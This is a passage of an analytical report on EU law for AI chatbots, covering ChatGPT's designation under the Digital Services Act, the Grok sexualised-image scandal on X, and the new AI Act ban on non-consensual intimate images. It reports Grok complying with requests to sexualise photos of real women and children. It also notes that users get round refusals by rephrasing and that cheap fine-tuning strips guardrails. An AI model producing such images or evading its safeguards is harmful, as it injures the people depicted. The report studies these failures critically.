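OpenAI could meet even a strict reading of Article 38 by offering a search that uses only the latest question, but this would break the follow-up questions ("and in Belgium?") that make a chatbot useful. The Commission could reasonably treat context from the current chat differently from a profile built up over months, because the nurse can reread what she typed ten minutes ago and start a new chat, while the profile is much harder for her to see or escape. She would still not know which of the three facts had affected the answer, and telling her may be more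 useful than adding another setting.

### Adverts beside a conversation

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. The adverts match the topic of the conversation and appear as "sponsored" cards beneath the answers, only for users on the free and low-cost Go tiers. Article 39 requires a public repository of the adverts a service has shown. Each entry must state whether the advertiser targeted "particular groups of recipients of the service" and, if so, the main parameters it used.

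Advertisers in ChatGPT supply *context hints*, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords their product may be relevant to. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for every advert, because they would show whether a company can ask for its adverts to appear when someone describes an illness or a failing marriage. She expects OpenAI to reply that the rule covers adverts aimed at groups of people, whereas hints describe conversations.

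On a literal reading, that reply has some force. But a hint such as "coping after a miscarriage" selects a group about as precisely as any demographic category could, and more intrusively. Keyword adverts on an ordinary search engine raise the same problem, though a few search terms usually reveal less than half an hour of conversation does. The Commission can issue guidelines on Article 39, and she urges it to settle the point that way.

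Even a full list of hints would show only what the advertiser asked for, not which conversations the adverts appeared beside. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI must also account for its advertising system in its risk assessment, which seems the better place to look for adverts that reach people in distress.

### Does the designation reach the chat?

OpenAI's user count covers only ChatGPT's search feature, but most people use ChatGPT mainly for other things. A teenager who tells ChatGPT he wants to hurt himself may well get a reply without any web search, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's risk assessment has to cover that conversation.

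Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the DSA's risk assessment duties cover ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search function. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate the two. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and they suggest that the chat function could be one. Even if it is not, they argue, an assessment of the search function must still examine how OpenAI designed the model, from its training data to the way it ranks sources, because those choices shape the answers that search users read. The DSA's preamble identifies algorithmic amplification and curation as a driver of systemic risk. The Commission says it can examine the functionalities behind ChatGPT and related systems, but only "where applicable".

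There are good arguments on the other side. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, which suggests that one app can be partly inside the strictest tier and partly outside it. Recital 119 treats a chatbot as a search engine only "to the extent" that it searches the web. And a "related system" is most naturally something that supports the designated service, as a recommender or an advertising system does. In ChatGPT, search is one of the tools that the chat uses, so it would be odd to say that the chat supports search.

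The comparison with Snapchat is limited, however, because Snapchat users know whether they are sending a message or posting publicly. ChatGPT has a single text box, and the software decides when a question needs the web. Counting only the searches would let OpenAI take a sensitive topic out of its assessment by having ChatGPT answer from its training alone. A law about risk should not reward that change, which would often make the answers less reliable.

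The case for applying the Act to the model is stronger than for the chat function. The model writes the search answers, and Article 34 expressly includes "algorithmic systems", so OpenAI can hardly assess its search function without assessing the model. If OpenAI then retrains the model to respond better to people in crisis, the teenager benefits whether or not ChatGPT searched. Safeguards that exist only in the chat, such as a warning during a long conversation, would still depend on the wider reading.

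ChatGPT's image tools are even further from search. If the man in the earlier example asked ChatGPT to undress his former colleague in a photograph, ChatGPT would not search the web, and the image model might not be the one that writes the answers. Only the broadest reading, that the designated service is ChatGPT as a whole, clearly covers his request. That reading fits the wording of the Commission's notice, which names ChatGPT and not "ChatGPT search". The first test will be what OpenAI includes in its assessment and whether the Commission accepts it.

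### How the AI Act defers to the DSA

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act for the same models. Under Recital 118 (ai-act-law.eu), regulators should presume that a model inside ChatGPT meets the Act's "corresponding obligations", except for significant risks that the DSA does not cover.

This works sensibly when ChatGPT gives users the wrong voting dates. OpenAI assesses the risk to elections once, under the DSA, and the AI Office does not ask for a second assessment.

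The DSA's list of systemic risks includes public security, so OpenAI could argue that the DSA already covers the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen. If regulators accepted that, a law about online services would displace the AI Act's rules for the most dangerous capabilities. The argument is weak for three reasons. First, the AI Act's presumption of compliance covers only *corresponding* obligations, and the DSA has no counterpart to the duty to protect a model's weights from theft. Second, the presumption applies only "to the extent" that the model is embedded in the designated service, and OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies. Third, the presumption appears in a recital, which cannot override Article 55, a binding provision.

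Recital 32 of the final text of the 2026 Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) makes the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is a designated service or part of one. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission officials who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether the AI Act prohibits a practice.

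The amended Article 75, in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), also gives the AI Office sole competence over every AI system that is a designated service or is integrated into one. This changes little for ChatGPT, since the AI Office already supervised systems whose provider also made the model. It matters more for a designated platform that builds in another company's model, because that platform would otherwise answer to national authorities under the AI Act.

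Recital 32 limits this coordination by letting officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's confidential DSA report revealed that a model readily produces abuse material, the AI Office would need OpenAI's consent to use the report in a case about the model, even though both teams work for the Commission. The rule protects companies that answer questions under one law from incriminating themselves under another, but the AI Office may have to request the same evidence again.

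### Who stays outside

CDT Europe complained that no law obliged the developer of a rented model to test it for harms such as discrimination before release. The designation addresses much of that complaint for ChatGPT itself, because the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks to fundamental rights. Helberger told Jahangir that the DSA also extends scrutiny from the model's own risks to the ways people might use it, such as spreading illegal content.

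OpenAI's DSA obligations for ChatGPT help the photo-editing app with two million users only if OpenAI fixes the problems it finds by retraining the model that the app rents. Under the DSA, OpenAI has no reason to prefer retraining to adding a filter or changing the system prompt in ChatGPT, neither of which would help the app. The app's maker will be able to read the published part of OpenAI's risk assessment, which is more than it gets under the code, but the assessment will describe ChatGPT and not the model as the app uses it.

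Other chatbots don't have these duties until they have enough EU users. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises any company whose assistant searches the web and has a large EU audience to treat designation as a matter of "when". That is fair for a handful of companies, but a rival with 30 million search users in the EU can run on an equally capable model, make the same mistakes about elections and have none of these duties. Designation under the DSA is based on size because harm grows with reach, and the test does cover ChatGPT, whose search function has 185.6 million users.

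The Digital Services Act treats a chatbot differently when it is part of a larger service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "as Grok is". Grok's risks therefore belong in the assessment of X, which had left Grok out of its reports.

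Some services will never fall under the DSA's strictest tier, however many users they have. A companion app, which offers conversation with an invented character, cannot be a search engine if it has no web search. It might count as a platform if users publish characters for one another. But if the company writes all the characters itself, the app could have 50 million European users, many of them teenagers, and still fall outside that tier.

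## Grok's sexualised images on X

The DSA already covers Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, when it runs inside X (formerly Twitter), which has been in the law's strictest tier since April 2023. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok for pictures of real women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and X took more than two weeks to stop most of it. The dispute is about what X should have done before launching the feature and why nobody made it comply.

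### From launch to restriction

Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X introduced the feature on 29 December. It let users alter photographs of real people, for instance by removing clothes or changing the pose. Users could ask Grok's public X account to put a woman in a bikini, and it would post the result where anyone, including her, could see it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce full nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes.

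On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

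X restricted the feature in stages:

- By 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports. That is thin evidence of what xAI knew, since a chatbot writes the account's posts.
- On 8 January X limited image creation through the account to users who pay for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. Newswav gives the date as 9 January.
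- On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026) notes that these applied to paying subscribers too.

Conger and colleagues found that, after X imposed its last limits, Grok ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

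### Counting the images

The two main estimates both start from the posts of Grok's public account.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
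| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

The Times used one AI model to pick out which of its images contained women and another to judge whether the images were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand.

The Center, a British non-profit that campaigns against online hate, also used AI to classify its images. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 of the 20,000 images met this definition and judged that 101 showed children. The Center then multiplied both shares by the 4.6 million total.

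The sampling error is tiny for the 3 million figure but much larger for the estimate for children, which is based on only 101 cases. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to about 28,000. Mistakes about age, such as taking a young-looking adult for a 16-year-old, would add to the uncertainty.

Some later accounts state the estimate more firmly than the Center did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the Center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. The Center's definition is also wider than a criminal one, since a picture of a child in swimwear may or may not be illegal, depending on the pose and the country. The legal case against X doesn't need a number this large, because even a handful of child sexual abuse images would be illegal content.

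Both estimates are based on classifying finished pictures, which do not show whether the person depicted consented or even exists, so neither is a count of victims. For example, Musk's bikini picture of himself is a sexualised image by the Center's definition. The estimates also leave out anything users made privately in the app.

The two results support each other on images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the Center's total showed women, close to the Times's 1.8 million. This agreement matters because Musk and the Center are opponents. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

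For scale, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. The comparison is loose, since a deepfake sex video is usually far worse than a bikini picture. But Grok published its pictures on one of the world's largest social networks, whereas visitors had to seek out the forum.

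### One group at every layer

xAI trained Grok, ran the chatbot that received each request and photograph, and owned X, where the images appeared. A complaint was therefore unlikely to go to the wrong company. In the case of the man who faked an image of his former colleague, the developer, chatbot operator, social network and search engine were separate companies, and each could blame another.

Notice and action applied because the images were posts on X, but it was poorly suited to the speed at which Grok produced them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's estimate at 190 sexualised images a minute. A woman could report one image while another user was requesting the next. Engadget also reports that 29% of the images of children in the Center's sample were still online on 15 January. Restricting the generator did far more than removing posts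 could have, and only the group that controlled Grok could restrict it.

X's usual defence is also weaker here because Grok's own account published the images. A host's liability exemption covers material that users provide, but Article 6 of the DSA removes it when the user acts under the host's authority or control. X could answer that xAI owned X and therefore controlled it, not the reverse. But it would be strange if a company could gain a host's protection for its own chatbot's posts by having its parent company run the chatbot.

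Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, for AlgorithmWatch, that the problem of non-consensual AI-generated sexual images on X extends far beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into them. He quotes an advert that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. With Grok, users no longer had to follow such an advert to another site.

### The Commission's case

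The Commission began with a request for information, which X answered. It then ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings. European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two suspected failures:

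- X may not have diligently assessed and reduced the risks from deploying Grok on its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
- X may not have carried out a special risk assessment of Grok's functions, and sent the Commission the report, before it deployed them.

According to Nairametrics, the provisions at stake are parts of Articles 34, 35 and 42. The Commission also widened a case it had opened against X in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. Virkkunen told Euronews (2026) that officials were also examining other risks from Grok.

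The second suspicion is more important because Article 34's rule on new functions with a critical impact applied before anyone was hurt. A breach of it should also be easier to prove than a failure to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" countermeasures, which is a matter of judgement. Article 42 requires platforms to send the Commission their risk reports, so the Commission can check whether it received one on Grok before the launch.

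X's best defence is probably that photo editing was not "critical". Grok had been generating images on X since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), so X could call editing an update to an existing feature. But editing created a new kind of risk, because it let any user turn a stranger's photograph into a sexualised picture and have it published at once.

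The test is what was likely on the day of launch, so the scale of what followed does not settle the point. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) argues that when such an outpouring occurs, the platform more than likely made no good-faith assessment. But an honest assessment can turn out wrong. X's own fixes are better evidence. If it could block the requests by 14 January, it could probably have blocked them on 29 December. A tester with one photograph and the word "bikini" would have found the problem in minutes.

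A report might not have changed the outcome. The DSA does not require the Commission's approval before a function launches, so X could have filed a short, reassuring report and launched the function the same day. But the report would have committed X to a position, which the Commission could have questioned in the first week of January, when it was still asking for information.

The case was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission appears to have published no preliminary findings on Grok, which would set out the breaches it suspects and invite X to reply. Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) mentioned interim measures as a possibility, but X's changes of 14 January had already made them much less urgent. The order to keep documents expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it.

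Eleven months is not slow for the Commission, which opened its case on Meta's scam adverts in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings only this December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports 20 sets of preliminary findings under the DSA so far, and fines against only three companies: Temu, AliExpress and X. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including its paid verification badges and the obstacles it created for researchers. In response to accusations of timidity, the Commission says its decisions have to stand up in court.

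The European Commission has shown that it will punish a poor risk assessment. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the €200 million fine on the shopping site Temu, which based its assessment on general information about e-commerce rather than the risks of its own service. If X had no assessment of Grok at all, it would struggle to argue that it did better than Temu.

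### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read X's three yearly risk reports and found that none mentions Grok as a potential risk. The DSA lets the largest platforms decide what goes into these reports, subject to an audit and the Commission's review, so she asked whether X was allowed to leave Grok out. Drawing on corporate law and the technical links between X and Grok, she found that xAI offers Grok in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under Article 34, and that X had to assess it in both cases.

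The conclusion is hard to avoid for the Grok account on X, because it publishes on the platform, takes instructions from users there and edits pictures that other users have posted. ChatGPT is a much harder case, where the question is whether the chat supports the search function or the other way round. The argument is weaker for Grok's standalone app and website, because pictures made with any other generator may also end up on X.

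None of the three reports mentions Grok. X became subject to the yearly duty in 2023 and Grok arrived on the platform in 2024, so the omission can be justified in the first report but not in the later two.

Vergnolle also found that X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of verifying ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which doesn't address what adults might do with pictures of children. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread as a "low risk item", arguing that its controls are working. The rating presumably describes the risk that remains after those controls, but X reached it without considering a tool that could produce such images.

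X and xAI have said little in public. Neither answered the Times's questions in January. X said in a statement that month that it was committed to making the platform safe for everyone and had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Its formal reply to the Commission is not public, and Vergnolle's article, which summarises a study still to appear, includes no response from the company. X may have an explanation for leaving Grok out. For example, it may have assessed the chatbot in a separate document, which would then be its best evidence in the Commission's case.

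### What the model-level rules added

xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and no other chapter. Outlook Business wrote at the time that this positioned the company as a "pro‑safety innovator". What the signature required in January 2026 depends partly on the model. Grok's pictures came from Aurora, a separate image generator that xAI had paired with the chatbot. If Aurora fell below the systemic-risk class, xAI owed only the AI Act's basic duties for it, such as documentation and a public summary of the training content. If it was already on the market before August 2025, xAI had until August 2027 to comply even with those duties.

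If Aurora was both new and in the higher class, xAI would have had to consider child abuse material and intimate images, but it could have decided that neither was a systemic risk. Seck and Maier criticise this discretion. Grok was dangerous because of how X had built it into the network, a product decision that the chapter barely covers.

Two other commitments in the chapter come closer. One is the 15-day rule on serious incidents, under which, on a broad reading, xAI should have sent the AI Office a report in January. These reports are confidential, so the public cannot know whether it did. The other requires signatories to give the people who manage systemic risk adequate resources. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that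 year. If the staffing figure is right, it is difficult to see how xAI could have kept the resources commitment for any systemic risk, whether or not it counted intimate images as one.

The AI Office could not have compelled xAI to do anything at the time, because its enforcement powers did not begin for another seven months. It may have raised Grok with xAI informally, but there is no public sign that it did. Its known inquiries since August 2026 have been into other matters. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins.

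The model-level rules had no publicly visible effect in January. They might have helped with the part of the problem that X left unsolved. X restricted Grok's account on X, but the Grok app kept fulfilling requests for sexualised images. If xAI had trained the model to refuse them, that would have covered both the account and the app.

The Office is better placed now because its supervision of AI systems covers Grok on X. It does so on two grounds, that xAI makes the underlying model and that X is a designated platform.

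### Did Europe need a new law?

European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* reports that in January about 50 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ban apps that create nude images. By the end of March both the Parliament and the Council had proposed such a ban as an amendment to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December. Vergnolle doubts that this was the best response. She argues that Grok lacked guardrails because the company had removed them or never built them, and that Europe should vigorously enforce the rules it has. Passing a new law is easier than fining Musk's company, however, and she notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

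She is largely right about Grok on X. Before the launch, the DSA required a risk assessment, named gender-based violence among the risks to assess, and provided for fines of up to 6% of turnover. X's reports were public, so anyone could see that they left out Grok, which had been on the platform since 2024. VOI also quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that Grok was known to produce antisemitic content, and by then the Commission had spent two years investigating how X managed its risks. It could have asked X in 2025 why the reports left out Grok.

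In some ways the DSA also covers more than the new law. Seck and Maier pointed out in March that the proposed bans covered realistic images of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would have fallen outside them. The DSA's risk duties also require platforms to consider lawful material that contributes to gender-based violence or damages people's well-being, and large numbers of bikini pictures of women who never agreed to them do both.

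When the ban took effect, Virkkunen made the case for new law in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, saying that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". As a criticism of the DSA in general, this overlooks Article 34, which applies before the harm. It fairly describes how the DSA worked in the Grok case, but the Commission enforces the DSA, so one would expect its officials to blame the statute before the enforcement. The announcement does not mention the proceedings against X.

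The case for the new law is much stronger for services other than X. The DSA's strictest duties apply to the Grok app and website only if these count as part of X, and they do not apply to a small nudification app that publishes nothing. The DSA also does not forbid offering a tool that makes such images. Seck and Maier add that existing law leaves victims with few routes to redress.

Vigorous enforcement in 2025 could probably have prevented most of what Grok published on X. It would not have stopped the man who wanted a fake nude of his former colleague from making one in an app, but it could have denied him a tool that published the picture for him. The Commission still has to show that the DSA can do that, and legislators wrote a ban and brought it into force in less time than the Commission has so far spent on the X case.

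## The EU ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images

After the Grok scandal, the EU added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices such as social scoring. Parliament and Council passed the amendment in July 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that otherwise mostly postpones or simplifies the Act's duties. Companies had until 2 December to adapt. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, thought the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. Entrevue (2026) quotes him as wanting to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

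### What the law forbids

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two points to Article 5. Both forbid anyone to place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it, if it generates or manipulates certain material:

- Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".
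- Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. Consent is irrelevant, and the child need not be identifiable or even real. The exception is for people with a "without right" defence under national law, such as police investigators or testers checking whether a system complies.

The exception for testers could help the trusted flaggers discussed earlier, who would otherwise commit a crime by checking whether a chatbot produces abuse images. It would help only where national law recognises the defence.

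Recital 12 of the regulation explains which images the ban covers. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The person has to look or sound real but the setting does not, so a convincing nude of a politician in an impossible setting would count, while a cartoon would not. Pictures that reveal no intimate parts, such as many of Grok's bikini images, fall outside the ban. An edit to an existing intimate picture counts only if it increases the exposure or changes the sexual activity shown. If a man used an AI editor to add his former partner's office to the background of a real nude photograph of her, the editor's provider would therefore not breach the ban. Other laws may still punish him for sharing the picture.

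A new paragraph 1a narrows the two points. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it makes a provider liable in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make the forbidden material. The second is when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. The second situation covers general chatbots and image generators not designed to undress people.

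Deployers violate the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A magazine that illustrates its articles using an image generator with weak safeguards does not violate it, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident.

The ban on use does not seem to cover the man who faked an image of his former colleague, because private individuals do not count as deployers under the AI Act, although press accounts often describe it as a ban on users in general. A regulator could argue that posting the picture under her name was not purely personal. If that argument fails, his punishment depends on criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes, but they have until June 2027 to do so. Fedorczyk found in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* that many national criminal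 codes did not yet cover such acts.

Fines for breaching the ban run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for developers who breach their duties for general-purpose models. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum at the *lower* of the two figures. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, so an order to leave the market may deter it more than the fine.

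### Forbidding a product because of what it makes

A content moderation duty usually begins when somebody finds or reports a particular picture. A model-level safety obligation begins before release, but it covers fake nudes only if the developer classes them as a systemic risk. The new ban applies without a published picture or a finding of systemic risk, so an authority could in principle prove a violation using a test account and photographs of volunteers, before there is any victim.

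The ban also has no size threshold. The photo-editing app with two million users, which escaped most of the other rules, now needs adequate safeguards or has to stop offering the feature. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that for a general-purpose tool, the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the forbidden content. A company could therefore switch off photo editing and keep the rest of its chatbot.

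Virkkunen argued that removing the images comes too late, and so does "being transparent about it", as the European Commission quotes her. She presumably meant labelling them as fake. With a label, a woman's colleagues would know that a nude of her is fake, but they would still have seen it.

Her argument is strong for intimate images because a few viewers are enough to cause harm and nobody can take back the copies. The harmful output is also fairly easy to define, since a realistic nude made without consent is harmful whatever the context. The false claim that the builder was convicted of fraud is different, because the same sentence would be lawful if it were true, and no filter can determine which builders have convictions. A ban on systems that "generate defamation" would cover every chatbot. Under Recital 14, the new prohibitions are a justified limit on free expression partly because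 they are so narrow.

The ban still borrows from content moderation. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them, and the recital gives notice-and-action mechanisms as an example of a possible safeguard. For this kind of content, the law therefore comes close to what Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed for generative models in 2023, but a victim who reports a picture has no right under the ban to a reasoned decision. Philipp Hacker cautiously welcomed the ban. According to Entrevue, he expects it to make such images harder to produce and to force at least large companies to think more about protective measures.

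### Which safeguards are enough

Providers can intervene at several points between the training of the model and the delivery of a picture:

- Whoever trains the model can clean the training data, typically by running a classifier over the images and dropping the sexual ones. The model then learns little about naked bodies, which also makes it worse at anatomical drawing. A company that rents a finished model cannot do this.
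- Refusal training works well against plain requests to undress someone and less well against users who keep rephrasing.
- A filter on the input checks the request, and any uploaded photograph, before the model starts. It is cheap, but it has to guess from the wording what the picture will show.
- An output classifier examines the finished picture before the user sees it, so the wording of the request no longer matters. It can recognise nudity but not consent. The simplest policy is to block every realistic nude, or at least every one that began with an uploaded photograph.
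- An operator that keeps control of its service can also watch for accounts that try again and again, and suspend them. Recital 12 suggests tracking and reporting misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

The recital's examples do not include provenance marks, the machine-readable marks described in the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). Article 50 requires providers to add these marks, but they do not stop a generator from making a picture.

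The difficult question is how well the safeguards have to work. Suppose an image service makes a million pictures a day, and 1,000 of them are fake nudes of real people. Its output classifier catches 98% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else. Each day it lets through 20 fake nudes, or about 7,300 a year, and blocks nearly 5,000 harmless pictures. A stricter setting would let through fewer fake nudes but block more harmless pictures, such as swimwear adverts and paintings.

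The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output. Recital 12 is a little softer, treating measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material, or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, given foreseeable misuse. Neither gives an error rate. The company in the example could plausibly claim to meet the recital's test, but a victim's lawyer would point to the article, which takes precedence over the recitals. Copying the market leaders may not be enough, because a measure has to be effective as well as up to date. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for sexual images of a person, but that users can get round the blocks.

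AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written in April during the negotiations, asked legislators not to ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort, since no provider can rule out every workaround. It called for companies to be liable if they had failed to install adequate safeguards, and for those safeguards to be tested regularly. The final text broadly follows this approach. A successful workaround does not by itself prove a breach, but the provider has to respond once it learns of the workaround.

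The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans the day the bans began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to choose their safeguards before seeing the draft, which may still change. Even the final guidelines will be the Commission's interpretation, which courts can reject, so for now providers have to meet the tests in the regulation.

### When someone else adapts the model

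The ban applies to AI systems, not to models on their own. If the photo-editing app runs on a rented model, the app is the system and its maker is the provider. The maker can't defend itself by saying that the model came from someone else. The ban doesn't directly require the model's developer to clean its training data or retrain the model for a customer, unless the developer offers a system of its own. The omnibus strengthened the duty of original providers to help companies that adapt their systems, but only where the result is a high-risk system, which a photo editor usually is not.

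The ban will probably affect the developer through its customers. An app maker that faces a fine has good reason to ask for evidence that the model refuses to make non-consensual intimate images, and to choose another supplier if it gets none. This puts pressure on the developer only if other suppliers are available.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to regulate because people can remove the safeguards. According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies such a model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has legally made a new system and is liable for it. She describes this rule as a response to groups such as AlgorithmWatch, which had warned that liability for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it.

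The ban can still apply to the original publisher, because the AI Act exempts much open-source software but not systems that fall under Article 5. If a publisher releases a ready-to-use image generator that undresses people on request, such images are foreseeable and users can make them without modifying the system. If the generator produces them only after somebody alters it, the case depends on whether the alteration was a "significant technical modification", which the article does not define.

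The duties of open-model publishers depend heavily on how regulators read that phrase. Sun and colleagues observed that a little cheap further training can defeat a model's guardrails. If regulators regard such training as significant, publishers face fairly little legal risk with modest protections. If they don't, a publisher may need to filter sexual images out of the training data before release, and even then others could train the model on such images later. The first reading seems closer to the text, because further training changes the model itself. Disabling a separate filter that came with the download is much harder to call significant.

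Recital 12 also adapts the duty to correct misuse to how a company distributes its system. The operator of a web service can fix a weakness for all its users within hours, while the publisher of a downloadable model can only improve the next version and warn people about the old one. If someone downloads an altered model and uses it at home, there may be no provider within reach and no deployer as the Act defines the term. In that case, only criminal law and the victim's civil claims remain.

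### Disguised apps and the stores that carried them

Most people who want a fake nude won't install a model on their own computer. The Commission notes that app stores are often the main way to reach these tools, and the stores have had trouble keeping them out. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested the top ten results for several obvious searches in the Apple and Google stores. Roughly 40% of the apps could show women nude or scantily clad, a wider category than the ban covers. Both stores also ran adverts for such apps. Google answered a report on the problem in April by saying many of the apps were now suspended, according to Android Authority's *Google says it's investigating the 'nudify' app problem on the Play Store* (2026).

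Other apps were harder to recognise. In November AI Forensics, a European non-profit, described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. The International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* summarises the findings, which Wired published first. Under certain conditions the apps loaded a hidden interface with dozens of explicit templates, some depicting sexual violence. What users saw could depend on their location, language and device identifier. One trigger appeared to be arriving through a Facebook or Instagram advert for the deepfake features. Users paid through Apple's and Google's payment systems.

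Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, took apart the apps' code and found a list of related apps and domains, which allowed the group to connect them. In September the group counted 27 of the apps on Google Play, where users had downloaded them over 350,000 times. That figure does not measure how many people made deepfakes, since some who downloaded the pet editor may never have seen its deepfake features. It also excludes downloads from Apple's store. The researchers linked the network to Chinese-language developers and a company registered in Hong Kong.

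Apple removed 19 apps after Wired contacted it, and said the apps had changed after passing its review. Google had already removed most of those in its store. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages. Each company saw a different part of the scheme, as Meta carried the adverts while the stores reviewed the harmless version of the apps and processed the payments. Someone who compared the advert with the store listing could have spotted the disguise.

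Meta's problem went beyond one network. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 adverts for such services since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but those adverts could reach customers until Meta took them down.

A store that merely carries another company's app is neither its provider nor its deployer, so the ban does not bind the store directly. The Commission instead used the DSA to send requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta on 2 December. It asked all four whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and asked the two app stores what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request is not an accusation of a breach, although formal proceedings followed one sent to X.

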